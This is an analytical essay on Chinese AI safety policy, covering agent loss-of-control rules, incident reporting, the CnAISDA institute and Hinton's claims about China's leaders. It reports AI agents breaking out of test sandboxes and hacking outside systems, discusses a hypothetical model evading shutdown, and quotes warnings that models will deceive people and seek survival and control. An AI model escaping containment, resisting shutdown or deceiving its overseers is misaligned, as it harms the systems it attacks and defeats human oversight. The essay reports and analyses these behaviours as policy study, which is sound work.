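In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued a policy that identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents. It requires developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and at recovering from it. Users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and keep the final say, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. The officials probably had in mind an agent that exceeds its instructions while doing ordinary work, which is a much smaller problem than an AI that competes with humanity for power. But being able to reliably interrupt an agent would help with both problems.

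On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, came closer to addressing the larger danger. She asked for particular vigilance about frontier models that break out of sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test them, and attack real systems. OpenAI's agents had escaped a sandbox in July and broken into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. The Straits Times reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. The CAC had also raised the danger of AI in biology by early September, according to a brief in Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, published two weeks before the dialogue.

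Officials have begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world. If the final text makes companies prove that people can stop their agents, it will be the best evidence so far that China's government will place burdens on companies to prevent loss of control. A general AI law is further away. In August, Sun Xiaobo said only that China was speeding up research into broader legislation.

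### When a test finds something dangerous

None of the documents above clearly requires a Chinese company to tell anyone if it finds, in testing, that an unreleased model can help a user design a pathogen. The Interim Measures don't yet apply, because the company isn't offering the model to the public. The four-hour deadline for reporting cybersecurity incidents probably doesn't apply either, because such an incident involves harm to a network, a system or data, and the test caused none. Framework 3.0 advises the company to assess and reduce the risk.

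The government can intervene when the company wants to launch a chatbot in China. The company must then complete the security assessment, and the CAC can stop the launch by refusing registration. But regulators would have to know about the danger, either because the company told them or because their own tests covered it.

In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the new framework by the state broadcaster 央广网, Li Yangchun, of a research institute under the CAC, described a system of self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, admitted in the same report that China still lacks routine professional testing of models' safety guardrails.

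The company could also publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. If it offered no service in mainland China, it could argue that the Interim Measures did not cover the release. Officials have informal ways to stop the release, because AI companies depend on the state's goodwill for registrations and contracts, but officials would need to act before the weights were published.

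If the model instead evades shutdown, the company's duty to report depends on where this happens. Inside a sealed test, the company's position is the same as with the pathogen. If the model breaks out and damages another company's systems, the four-hour rule applies, and if it disrupts a power grid, the grid's operator has one hour to report it. Officials would therefore learn about an accident quickly but might never hear about an earlier test in which the model evaded shutdown. This would limit what China could report to the United States through the incident channel.

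### What developers do voluntarily

Chinese companies have promised more than the law requires. In December 2024, several signed safety commitments, organized by an industry alliance, that largely copy those of foreign developers. Companies repeated the commitments in July 2025 under CnAISDA, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, was missing from the second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The article also checked whether companies had kept the promises they made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. It found that none of the Chinese signatories had, and that compliance among companies from other countries was also patchy.

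The most detailed Chinese plan for handling extreme risks comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which published it in July 2025. They define "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as thresholds that no model should cross. Under the plan, a developer should suspend development or deployment of any model that crosses a red line. This would give the company in the example above a much clearer instruction than anything in Chinese law.

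In 2025 the state-backed laboratory also published results from testing recent Chinese and foreign models against these lines. It found that none had crossed a red line or the yellow line for cyberattacks, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

Testing by other state bodies has been uneven. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity" in its first safety benchmark in April 2024. Its update a year later covered only hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, from the newsletter ChinAI, points out this narrowing.

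CAICT reversed course in February 2026 by releasing a much larger benchmark that includes frontier risks, as AI Safety in China reported. TC260 had meanwhile set up a working group on AI safety. But CAICT invites companies to register for its assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline.

Concordia runs its own tests of leading models without waiting for volunteers. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, according to AI Safety in China. If Chinese officials read these reports, they know that the danger they describe in the framework is growing faster than the protection against it.

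Some companies have begun to show restraint voluntarily. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. An open-source company loses attention and users when it delays a release, so the delay shows more concern than signing a list of commitments. Yet Z.ai had also promoted the same abilities, claiming that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws and presenting GLM-5.3 as a gift to defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) describes Chinese developers tuning their open models for cyber tasks while some American companies slowed their releases.

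The Asia Society analysts heard that most Chinese frontier developers treat safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority of their own. Some people they met blamed American limits on computing power, which they said leave less for testing. That argument is convenient for companies that want more chips, though it may be partly true. If developers do only what the rules require, the lack of a binding rule on dangerous capabilities matters more than it would in an industry that tested for them anyway.

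### The pressure to spread AI

Officials have much firmer orders to spread AI than to restrain it. In the "AI+" policy of August 2025, the State Council set adoption targets of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030 for smart devices, agents and similar applications. Johnson stresses that the policy covers science, industry, consumption and government, with a further milestone in 2035. None of the safety instruments above sets a comparable deadline for testing models for dangerous capabilities. The NDRC and the industry ministry, which signed the agent policy in May, also have to help meet the adoption targets, so they could find a strict safety standard inconvenient.

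Open models add to the difficulty. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from an American think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers that produce highly capable systems and publish the weights. Anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards, whatever the developer promised the CAC. But open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after finding more restricted American models less useful. Chinese officials who favour open models can therefore argue for them on safety as well as commercial grounds.

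Beijing introduced export controls on AI in October 2026. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad of Concordia wrote in AI Safety in China that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

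## Geoffrey Hinton's claim that China's engineer-leaders understand the danger

Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known scientist to argue that China's leaders understand how dangerous AI could become. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. Since leaving Google in 2023, he has spent most of his time warning that AI may take control from people. He thinks China's leaders are likely to understand this danger because many of them trained as engineers. If he is right, American negotiators would be dealing with people who already have a reason to want limits on AI.

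### The visit to Shanghai

Hinton first visited China in July 2025, according to Liang and Chen's *Geoffrey Hinton's first China visit*. On 24 July he and other scientists met Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and a Politburo member. Two days later he gave a keynote speech at WAIC. In *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, Jin and Qian (2025) quote him as saying that AI agents will want to survive and gain more control, because both help them achieve whatever goals people give them. He compared humanity to someone with a tiger cub, who must either train it not to attack or get rid of it, and said people have no way to get rid of AI. On the same trip he signed a statement on AI safety with Chinese and Western researchers.

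His hosts therefore let him give his warning in public, but the official account of his meeting with Chen doesn't mention AI taking over. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city and said he wanted to steer it in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction". It also reports that Hinton and the other guests praised Shanghai's progress in innovation, industry and governance.

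Someone may still have raised the subject. Official summaries can omit even Xi's own warnings, as the one from January 2026 did, so city officials could easily have left out a guest's. But the account doesn't show that Chen shared Hinton's fear.

In July 2026 Chen met Richard Sutton, another famous AI scientist, who has argued that people should accept AI as humanity's successor. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Recap* (2026), Chen spoke of a "historic opportunity" and invited Sutton to connect his research with Shanghai's strengths. Chen's staff seem to write up such visits in much the same way whatever the guest believes about AI.

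### What Hinton claimed

Hinton described his impressions to the Financial Times in September 2025. Chang and Hsiao report in *AI guru warns superintelligence could endanger humanity; praises China's AI governance* that he credited many Chinese officials with a deeper understanding of AI's existential risks, citing his discussions in Shanghai. He also praised the engineering backgrounds of China's leaders.

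When the interviewer asked whether China could be trusted to protect all of humanity, Hinton asked in return whether one could trust the United States, or Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Geoffrey Hinton's shocking revelations* (2025). This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that Americans are more trustworthy, but it gives no reason to trust China.

*Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025) contains a fuller version of the claim, which he gave that December to the head of TMTPost, a Chinese technology publisher. Hinton said the Chinese leadership was "far more likely" to understand what AI is and the existential threat, "because a lot of the leadership are engineers". He had just called Trump impossible to collaborate with, so he was mainly comparing Beijing with Washington.

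Chinese media have good reason to repeat Hinton's compliment. In November 2026 the Shanghai news site Guancha published a translation of his interview with the American television programme *Firing Line*, under a headline quoting him as saying that China understands AI far more deeply than the US government does.

Hinton never set his argument out step by step. To support hopes of an agreement, it needs four premises:

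1. Many of China's leaders are engineers.
2. Engineers grasp more readily than other politicians how AI works.
3. People who grasp how AI works come to fear that it will take over.
4. Leaders who have this fear act on it when they make policy.

### How many leaders are engineers

According to their official biographies, three of the seven Standing Committee members chosen in 2022 first studied an engineering subject. Xi studied chemical engineering, Li Qiang agricultural mechanization, and Ding Xuexiang metal forging. The other four studied philosophy, political economy, Chinese literature and French. In the full Politburo chosen that year, nine of the 24 members had a first degree in engineering.

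| Standing Committee chosen in | Members | First studied engineering or geology |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 9 | 9 |
| 2007 | 9 | 8 |
| 2012 | 7 | 2 |
| 2017 | 7 | 1 |
| 2022 | 7 | 3 |

Hinton's description fits the leaders around Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, much better than those around Xi. Still, three out of seven is a high share compared with Washington, where lawyers and businesspeople dominate, so his statement about numbers is correct if "a lot" means a large minority.

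Chen Jining is unusual among the nine engineers. He has a doctorate in environmental engineering from Imperial College London and was president of Tsinghua University, one of China's best. Hinton may have met the Politburo member most like a scientist, so anyone who judged the other 23 by Chen would probably overrate them.

### What an old engineering degree teaches about AI

Xi, Li and Ding could not have learned much about modern AI as students. Xi finished his course in 1979 and the other two finished theirs in 1982, before Hinton and two colleagues published their 1986 paper on backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks. Xi entered university in 1975, near the end of the Cultural Revolution, when political recommendation counted for more than examinations. After university, all three made their careers mostly in party and government offices.

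Hinton could answer that the degree matters because it shapes how a person thinks. An engineer has learned some mathematics, knows that machines fail, and may follow a scientist's explanation faster than a lawyer would. This is plausible, but engineering habits could also mislead. In the *Firing Line* interview, Hinton stressed that a neural network differs from ordinary software, in which a programmer specifies each step. People write only the procedure by which the network learns, and they don't fully know what it has learned. Someone used to machines built from a plan may find this harder to accept than someone with no expectations.

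Chinese leaders can learn about AI more directly by asking people who work on it. Lecturers at the two Politburo study sessions on AI came from the field. The leadership also invites scientists to its summer retreat at Beidaihe, a seaside resort. *China's hi-tech scientists have a moment in the Beidaihe sun*, from the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post, describes one such gathering of nearly five dozen researchers, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Cai Qi, whose first degree was in political economy, greeted them.

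Such contact can inform leaders regardless of what they studied. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that the ideas of leading scientists help inspire and shape Chinese policy. However, SCMP linked the Beidaihe invitations to China's drive for technological self-reliance, so the leaders may have been more interested in hearing how to build AI faster than how it could go wrong.

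### Does understanding lead to fear?

People who understand AI far better than any politician disagree about whether it will take over. In the *Firing Line* interview, the presenter told Hinton that Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI scientist, accepts that AI brings urgent risks but considers talk of extinction overblown and distracting. According to 聯合新聞網's *川普把AI改名「超級智慧」 辛頓：證明他對AI幾乎一無所知*, Jensen Huang, an electrical engineer who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, objects that Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction has no scientific basis.

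Hinton answers that the public should look at who has something to lose. Some researchers gave up jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google to warn about the danger, he says, while the people who deny it tend to own AI companies. That is a good reason to discount Huang's opinion. But Hinton is also conceding that a person's interests can keep him from fearing AI even if he knows how it works. This could apply to China's leaders, who have a very large interest in AI succeeding.

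Gao Wen is the most telling Chinese example. He directs a major state laboratory, belongs to a national committee that advises on AI strategy, and gave the lecture at the Politburo's 2018 study session. According to the Russian news agency TASS, he told a forum in Hong Kong that development is the main thing and that China shouldn't restrict AI because of "one fear or another". He made an exception for systems that can exceed their design limits or change their own goals. So Gao recognizes the danger that worries Hinton but still sees no need to slow down.

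Technical training can also make people confident that they can control a danger. Brian Tse of Concordia told the news agency AFP that Beijing sees AI as similar to electricity or the car, very useful and "ultimately manageable through regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*). The technology writer Afra Wang gives a political reason for such confidence in Vedomosti's *NYT* (2026), a Russian summary of New York Times reporting. She says the state's extensive control over infrastructure and people makes it harder to imagine a computer program escaping that control. Chinese officials had heard similar warnings about the internet and managed to control it.

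An engineer's confidence influenced Chinese policy badly in one well-known case. Around 1980, Song Jian, a missile scientist, applied the mathematics of control systems to population growth, and his projections helped persuade the leadership to adopt the one-child policy. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has documented how much authority his methods had with officials who could not check them. This is a reason not to assume that engineers are cautious, though one case can't establish how they treat risk in general.

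Fear of AI may nevertheless be spreading within the party. On 16 November 2026 its theoretical journal, Qiushi, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The journal did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may think the warning reflects only its own view rather than a change in policy.

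Even if the Qiushi article reflects the leaders' views, their education doesn't explain those views well. Xi, Li and Ding already had their degrees when the party chose the present leadership in 2022, but Chinese warnings became much stronger between then and 2026. Tse's explanation fits the timing better. He attributes the change to sudden gains in AI abilities, incidents that acted as "warning shots", and the automation of AI development.

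### Does fear shape policy?

The engineers who might fear AI are also in charge of spreading it. Li Qiang does this through the State Council's "AI+" plan, and Ding through the party's science and technology commission. Li addressed the Shanghai conference on the day Hinton spoke there about tiger cubs. According to Geopolitechs, Li offered to work with other countries on technological breakthroughs, and promised more open-source AI and a balance between development and safety.

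Xi, Li and Ding have all warned about AI in public. They may have done so because they understand the danger, as Hinton claims, or because leaders in their positions are expected to give speeches about AI. The plainest Chinese warning, the "runaway wild horse" remark of 2023, came from a diplomat, Zhang Jun.

Kyle Chan (2026), writing in the New York Times, says that existential risk is not central to Chinese AI policy. He attributes this to Chinese companies, which have less computing power than American ones, expecting it to be a long time before AI might rapidly improve itself beyond human control. Policymakers seem to agree, so they concentrate on securing supply chains and getting AI into the economy. Chan does see limited signs that Beijing has begun to take large-scale threats, especially cyberattacks, more seriously.

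On 13 September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI's dangers. His main concern was that deepfakes and influence operations could ruin social stability, followed by cyberthreats. Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen didn't mention human extinction. Chen is responsible for intelligence and could be expected to emphasize hostile foreigners, so his priorities aren't necessarily the whole leadership's. But his essay does show that a senior official can take AI very seriously without writing about the extinction risk that worries Hinton.

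Hinton's argument therefore fails mainly in its later steps. A fair number of China's top leaders are engineers, and they may follow an explanation of AI more easily than most politicians. But that doesn't make it likely that they fear an AI takeover enough to slow China's AI development.

### Where interests align

Hinton's hopes for cooperation also rest on a second argument, which doesn't depend on Chinese leaders having studied engineering. He told Zhao that people cooperate when their interests are aligned and compete when they are opposed. No government wants AI to take over, and neither Washington nor Beijing wants AI to make it easy to create new viruses, so he expects them to cooperate on both. He sees no chance of cooperation on cyberattacks, fake videos or lethal autonomous weapons, because one country's gain is another's loss.

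Hinton had said earlier, in remarks reported by MIT Sloan, that humanity was "all in the same boat" with respect to the existential threat. But countries that face the same threat can still disagree about whether they are in danger. If Chan is right, many Chinese policymakers think the dangerous moment is far away and would sacrifice little now to prevent it.

Two governments can also keep taking a risk that both dislike. The United States and China would each lose if AI escaped control, but each would also lose if the other got powerful AI first. A government that expects its rival to press on may decide that stopping alone would make it lose the race without making anyone safer. Hinton himself said that the race between the two countries makes the danger worse, according to Inc. Russia's summary of an interview. Their shared interest means both could gain from a deal, but each would still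 need some assurance that the other was keeping it.

Hinton may be too pessimistic about cyberattacks. China and the United States have opposed interests when one attacks the other, but both lose if criminals use AI to attack banks, or if an AI agent breaks out of a test and starts hacking by itself. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that the two powers were developing "a more realistic and shared understanding" of AI risks, and AFP mentioned crisis alert systems as a possible area of cooperation. The two countries would have little reason to choose the incident channel if their interests in this field were entirely opposed.

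As Hinton says, both governments want to keep terrorists from designing viruses with AI. But strong limits on misuse are hard to combine with open weights, so they would probably burden Chinese companies more, since those companies rely on open weights much more than their American rivals do. China could sincerely share the aim and still resist such limits.

### National institutes that share methods

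Hinton's proposal is designed for governments that don't trust each other. Each country would have a research institute with access to that country's smartest AI. The institute would test techniques for making an AI not want to take control and tell the other countries which ones worked, without revealing how its best model was built. At WAIC he called for an international research network along these lines, according to the Russian outlet RBC.

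He told Zhao that European countries, and perhaps Singapore and South Korea, could begin collaborating, and that China might be a very important partner. The United States could join later, since he didn't expect it to collaborate under Trump. He compared this to the International Space Station, where Americans and Russians worked together while their governments were getting along very badly.

The proposal doesn't require any country to slow down or to let foreigners inspect its laboratories, so governments might accept it even if they were only slightly worried about a takeover. Hinton also thinks they would share their findings out of self-interest. He told Jin and Qian that a country that found a good method would be "very happy to share it", because it doesn't want AI taking over anywhere else.

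The main objection is that methods for making AI safer often make it more capable too. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind the raters prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI applied it to a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and human raters preferred that model's answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The technique later helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. A government that shared a method like this with a rival would also help the rival build a better product.

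Hinton replies that making an AI not want control is "more or less independent" of making it smarter. That wording allows for exceptions, and he could add that institutes need not share everything. They could publish tests that reveal deception and hold back training methods that improve performance. Even a method with some commercial value might be worth sharing if it made a rival's AI much less likely to escape. But each government would have to decide case by case, and security officials would probably want to keep secret anything they were unsure about.

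It would also be hard to check another institute's results. If Chinese researchers reported that a technique had worked on their best model, Americans could try it only on American models, where it might work differently. They would have to trust the original result or ask for details that China wanted to keep secret.

Beijing would also find Hinton's favourite technique hard to accept. He believes people cannot stay in charge of something much smarter than themselves, and he wants developers to build AI that cares for humans as a mother cares for her baby. He told Zhao that the heads of big technology companies wouldn't like the idea because "we're the babies". Xi would have the same objection, since he insists AI must always remain under human control.

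## China's AI safety institute and the scientists behind it

Hinton's plan would need a Chinese institute with access to the country's most capable AI. Since February 2025, China has had a national AI safety institute of a kind, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. It has no known power to examine a company's unreleased model. Several of its leading figures have warned for years that AI could escape human control or wipe out humanity. If Chinese scientists have passed that fear on to the Politburo, these are the people most likely to have done so.

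### How the institute came about

The idea for the institute came from a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews. In 2021 a committee advising the science ministry, chaired by the Tsinghua University policy scholar Xue Lan, published ethical norms stating that AI should always remain under human control. In May 2023 leading Chinese academics signed an international statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

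The model for a Chinese AI safety institute came from abroad. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England that China attended, Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes. Some Chinese experts wanted a counterpart that could join their discussions, and several publicly welcomed the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024. A month later, the party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, which some people took as a sign that it supported the idea.

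Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role. They founded new bodies, and some put up websites claiming to represent China's national institute. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" and later led a municipal institute in Beijing. Meanwhile, other countries' institutes had formed an international network without China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets CnAISDA as China's bid for a place in that network.

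The founders presented CnAISDA at a side event of the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing was in Paris as Xi's special envoy. But Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, written by someone who went to several side events, describes the official delegation as low-key.

### A coalition of existing bodies

*Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, lists CnAISDA's eight founding members: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two research bodies under the industry ministry (CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, or CCID).

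By forming a coalition, the government avoided choosing a winner among the rivals. Canada, France and India had built their institutes in a similar way. Singer and colleagues were surprised that CCID was on the list, since it had done little on AI. It mostly supports industry associations, and one of its branches offers testing services to the military industry. The researchers suggest it may handle administration or argue for economic development among members who worry about safety.

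The founders also tailored the name to its audience. "Safety" comes before "development" in the English name but after it in the Chinese one. The Chinese name also uses "network", which describes the body better than the English "association".

CnAISDA's standing with the government is vague. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who has been its main public voice, wrote that it had government support. According to AI Frontiers, an NDRC official later publicly confirmed this, which fits what Sheehan heard about the NDRC overseeing it. But in October 2025 it still had no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. It used Tsinghua's address and telephone number.

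In their founding document, the members asked for scientific agreement on red lines and for ways to stop the spread of dangerous models. In the English version, they also asked countries to set "early warning thresholds" for AI that could threaten human existence. In the Chinese version, they asked only for early warning (预警) of such systems. A threshold would commit a government to more, because it fixes in advance when a system counts as dangerous.

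Stopping the spread of dangerous models would also be hard to reconcile with Fu's defence of open source. In a newspaper article about the launch, she accepted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that outsiders can also find their faults more easily.

By July 2026 CnAISDA was more active. It organised a closed meeting at the World AI Conference on testing frontier AI and recognising one another's safety standards. The meeting was for more than 70 people, including members of British and American delegations. Yao presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated testing. CnAISDA's members still did the technical work, and the organisers described CnAISDA as a "platform" for dealing with foreign institutes.

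Paul Triolo, writing for the Asia Society after the conference, thinks foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. He sees a division of labour in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the tools for testing models, while groups in Beijing, including Tsinghua's and Zeng's, work out which risks to test for. He also sees a weakness in this arrangement, because the Shanghai laboratory develops frontier models itself and so would be judging its competitors, and there is little public evidence that it can demand their models before release.

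### What Yao, Zeng and Xue have said

Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. At the World AI Conference in July 2024 he said people had found a way to create a "new species" many times more powerful than themselves. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he added. MIRI quotes a more specific reason for concern that he gave in June 2025: "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." If he is right, developers could not rely on tests to judge how a model would behave afterwards.

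At CnAISDA's meeting in July 2026, Yao listed three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". His concerns had broadened since 2024 but still included loss of control.

Zeng Yi has been the most explicit about extinction. He told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI might wipe out and replace humanity, and that this danger already existed and would persist. He also said people had given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. In March 2024 he said a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. At an event with the American senator Bernie Sanders on 29 April 2026, he said nobody had "a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough" to rule out catastrophe.

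Xue Lan talked mainly about institutions at the same event. He said there were many regional and bilateral agreements on AI, but that "these efforts are fragmented and not as effective as they should be."

Three months later Xue spoke to People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, in an interview that Pekingnology (2026) translated. Of the three kinds of risk he described, he called loss of control "the most concerning one". He worried that AI might enter a cycle of improving itself without human engineers, a stage he said "must be avoided". But when the interviewer asked whether a pause in development could work, he did not say. He also praised Xi's foresight at length and said there was little reason to expect more from the United States.

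Scientists in China have to be careful about contradicting the party, so their public remarks need some interpretation. Logogram argues that they have considerable freedom where the leaders have not settled on a view, and that their choice of topics is some indication of what they think. Many of these remarks were made in Chinese at events without foreigners, so the speakers were probably not performing for the West. Some may still want to look far-sighted, but this is more likely of newcomers than of Yao, Zeng and Xue, who have repeated their warnings for years and signed joint statements with Western scientists.

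### Chinese experts who disagree

Others in Chinese AI, including some at CnAISDA's member institutions, have different priorities. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), the Tsinghua researcher Dong Ting argues that "AI risk is constructed", with governments, companies and professions each defining the danger in a way that suits them. In Dong's account, Americans stress existential risk from frontier models because that makes American companies both the source of the danger and the necessary partners in controlling it. Dong says that China's own description of AI safety as a "global public good" also serves a purpose, since it challenges Western dominance.

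A warning can be true even if it serves the interests of the person giving it, and Dong accepts that the world needs technical safeguards regardless of who defines the risks. But the article helps explain why a Chinese official might see talk of extinction as part of an American agenda.

Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, has given more weight to the faults of present AI systems. In 2022 he said people had expected to lose control of machines only when machines became as intelligent as humans, but had already lost it while machine intelligence was rudimentary. He meant that neural networks were unreliable and hard to explain, and he was more concerned about fraud with faked videos than about weapons. He is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise faults that companies can pay to fix. Yet he has also said that humans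 would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He disagrees with Zeng more about what to worry about first than about whether the distant danger is real.

Huang Tiejun, who chairs BAAI, signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. By 2025 he thought it better to strengthen defences than to slow AI down, and said that one should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear because it is sharp. Logogram points out that BAAI itself has not produced much safety research. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wants safety to advance at the same rate as capability, and his laboratory has done much of China's best work on testing for dangerous abilities.

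Li Meng, a former vice minister of science, shared a panel with Xue in March 2026 at a forum run by the State Council's research centre. According to the organisers' summary, he wanted to move from "AGI anxiety" to humans and machines evolving together, but he also said people must resolutely prevent AI from acquiring abilities beyond human control.

The wider profession is more concerned with fairness between countries. In April 2026, 16 Chinese scientific societies issued a joint initiative on AI governance. They called security a "baseline requirement" and condemned technological hegemony and "exclusive 'small circles'", according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*. The report doesn't mention extinction or loss of control, but it refers to a recent dispute in which a leading AI conference barred some Chinese scholars from submitting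 papers, citing an American sanctions list. Scientists who feel shut out of their field may well see exclusion as the more urgent problem.

Developers seem to be even further from Zeng's view. Alvin Wang Graylin, another Asia Society writer, found in July 2026 that loss of control was largely absent from Chinese AI laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutions were giving it more attention.

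### From the scientists to the leaders

The worried scientists have several ways to reach officials. Xue advises the State Council from outside. Zeng sits on the national AI governance committee, whose 2021 norms Xue oversaw. Fu spent her career in the Foreign Ministry and now leads a security research centre at Tsinghua. Yao has received a public letter from Xi praising his scientific work. These connections show that officials respect the scientists, but not that Xi or anyone else on the Standing Committee has heard and accepted the case that AI could cause extinction.

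Lectures to the Politburo would be a more direct route to China's leaders. Gao Wen gave the lecture on AI in 2018 and Zheng Nanning gave the one in 2025, but AI Frontiers names neither among CnAISDA's leaders. Gao, who thinks China shouldn't let fear hold AI back, comes from Peking University, one of CnAISDA's eight founding members. So China's leaders can draw on CnAISDA's member institutions without hearing the warnings of the scientists who lead it.

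The best evidence of influence is the wording of documents. Xi's demand in 2026 that AI stay "always under human control" closely matches the 2021 norms. Xue also led the drafting of a July 2024 paper that called AI safety a global public good, and by September 2025 Dong could present this as China's position. Ideas about preventing loss of control have also reached technical documents. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that Framework 2.0 recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. But officials can borrow a phrase for their own purposes, and human control is a common demand, so Xi's drafters could have taken it from many places.

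Singer and colleagues suggest that the CnAISDA group may have influenced Xi's thinking, citing his remarks at the April 2025 study session. The institute itself is very unlikely to have done so, because it was only about ten weeks old and a Politburo lecture can take more than three months to prepare. Its members had been advising officials for years, though, so they could have influenced the session as individuals. But the session's readout didn't mention loss of control, which Yao, Zeng and Xue have all emphasised as a danger. The requests to officials also largely followed existing plans.

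Alternatively, the government may have permitted CnAISDA because it was useful in diplomacy. The launch in Paris, the English website and the choice of a former diplomat as spokeswoman all support this. So does the institute's lack of a budget or power over companies, which meant the government gave up almost nothing by permitting it. Singer and colleagues themselves think the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions.

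Both explanations could be true, since a government might approve an institute for diplomatic reasons and then listen more to the people who run it. Singer and colleagues proposed the July 2025 World AI Conference as an early test of the institute leaders' influence. The conference showed little sign of it. Li Qiang spoke of balancing development and security, and companies repeated voluntary promises.

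Xi's speech at the same conference a year later was much closer to the group's views. Triolo heard a leading safety researcher joke that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". By then, though, Chinese leaders had also seen AI become far more capable, so they may have needed less persuading. Diplomacy still better explains why CnAISDA exists. The scientists' influence on Xi is plausible, and they probably helped most by having ideas and wording ready when officials wanted them.

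### Compared with the American and British institutes

| | CnAISDA | US institute (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Network of eight existing bodies | Part of the Commerce Department | Government institute |
| Main work | Represents China abroad; members do research and testing | Tests models and works on standards | Tests models and does safety research |
| Yearly budget | None of its own as of October 2025 | $15 million | Nearly $90 million |
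| Access to unreleased models | No known right to demand it | Mainly through companies' cooperation | Mainly through companies' cooperation |

The two Western budgets come from *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Lee and Hedlin, 2026), a Spanish version of a Project Syndicate article. Lee and Hedlin point out that the British institute has about six times as much money as the American one, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. The American institute is therefore a low standard of comparison. CnAISDA still falls short of it because the Americans have a government office whose job is to test models.

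China's government has more authority over its companies than either Western government, but the authority and the technical expertise are in different institutions. Regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public AI service. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that no independent evaluator has a right to remain inside a laboratory while it develops a model. Lee and Hedlin add that many of the best technical experts work in institutes that cannot make companies show them their most advanced models. When the government wanted to discuss limiting the release of such models, it sent people from the CAC and the NDRC to the laboratories, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026), a Slovenian version of the same article.

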